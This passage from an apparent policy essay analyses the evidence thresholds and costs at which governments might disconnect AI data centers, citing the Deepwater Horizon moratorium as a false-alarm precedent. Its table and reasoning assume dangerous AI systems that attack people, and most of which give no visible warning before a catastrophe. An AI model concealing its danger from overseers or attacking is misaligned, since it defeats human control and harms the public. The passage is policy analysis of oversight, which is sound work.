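| Evidence so far | Probability of catastrophe | Share of harm a shutdown would prevent | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 0.3% | 50% | 1% |
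| Contained incident | 1% | 40% | 1.25% |
| Damage traced to an AI | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Attack under way | 50% | 0.5% | 100% |

The probability never passes the threshold, so a government that followed the rule would leave the facilities running at every stage, including the last. This happens because the evidence improves more slowly than the shutdown loses its effect, even though nobody in the example is timid or corrupt. Many dangerous systems would also skip the later stages. Under the earlier table's assumption, only one in ten would mount a visible attack before the catastrophe, so a government that waited for one would get no such warning from the other nine.

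Governments could act on weaker evidence, but they would be wrong most of the time. If a government disconnected facilities whenever the probability of a catastrophe reached 1%, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary. At $50 billion each, 100 shutdowns would cost $5 trillion, the same amount saved by preventing half of one $10 trillion catastrophe. Even if the savings slightly exceeded the cost, no elected government could survive many such mistakes.

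False alarms can also do damage that outlasts the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed, from the real danger at one rig, that every other deepwater rig was equally dangerous. The department replaced it with a second order that had the same effect. Perez cites a legal study that put the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Rigs left the region, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of this harm may have come from the oil spill itself, but an AI company that lost its facilities to a mistaken order would surely cite the precedent.

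Weaker evidence can justify a cheaper measure. A bad laboratory result would pass the earlier 0.1% threshold for suspending one AI service. Isolating a suspect data center under a short emergency order, like those Perez proposes, could be cheaper still. At the Carnegie researchers' rate, three days offline would cost the owner of a new 100-megawatt site about $20 million. But if a government suspended a service every time the probability reached 0.3%, about 997 of every 1,000 suspensions would be false alarms. Companies could cite these errors when challenging later orders, and officials who had been wrong several times might start waiting for proof again.
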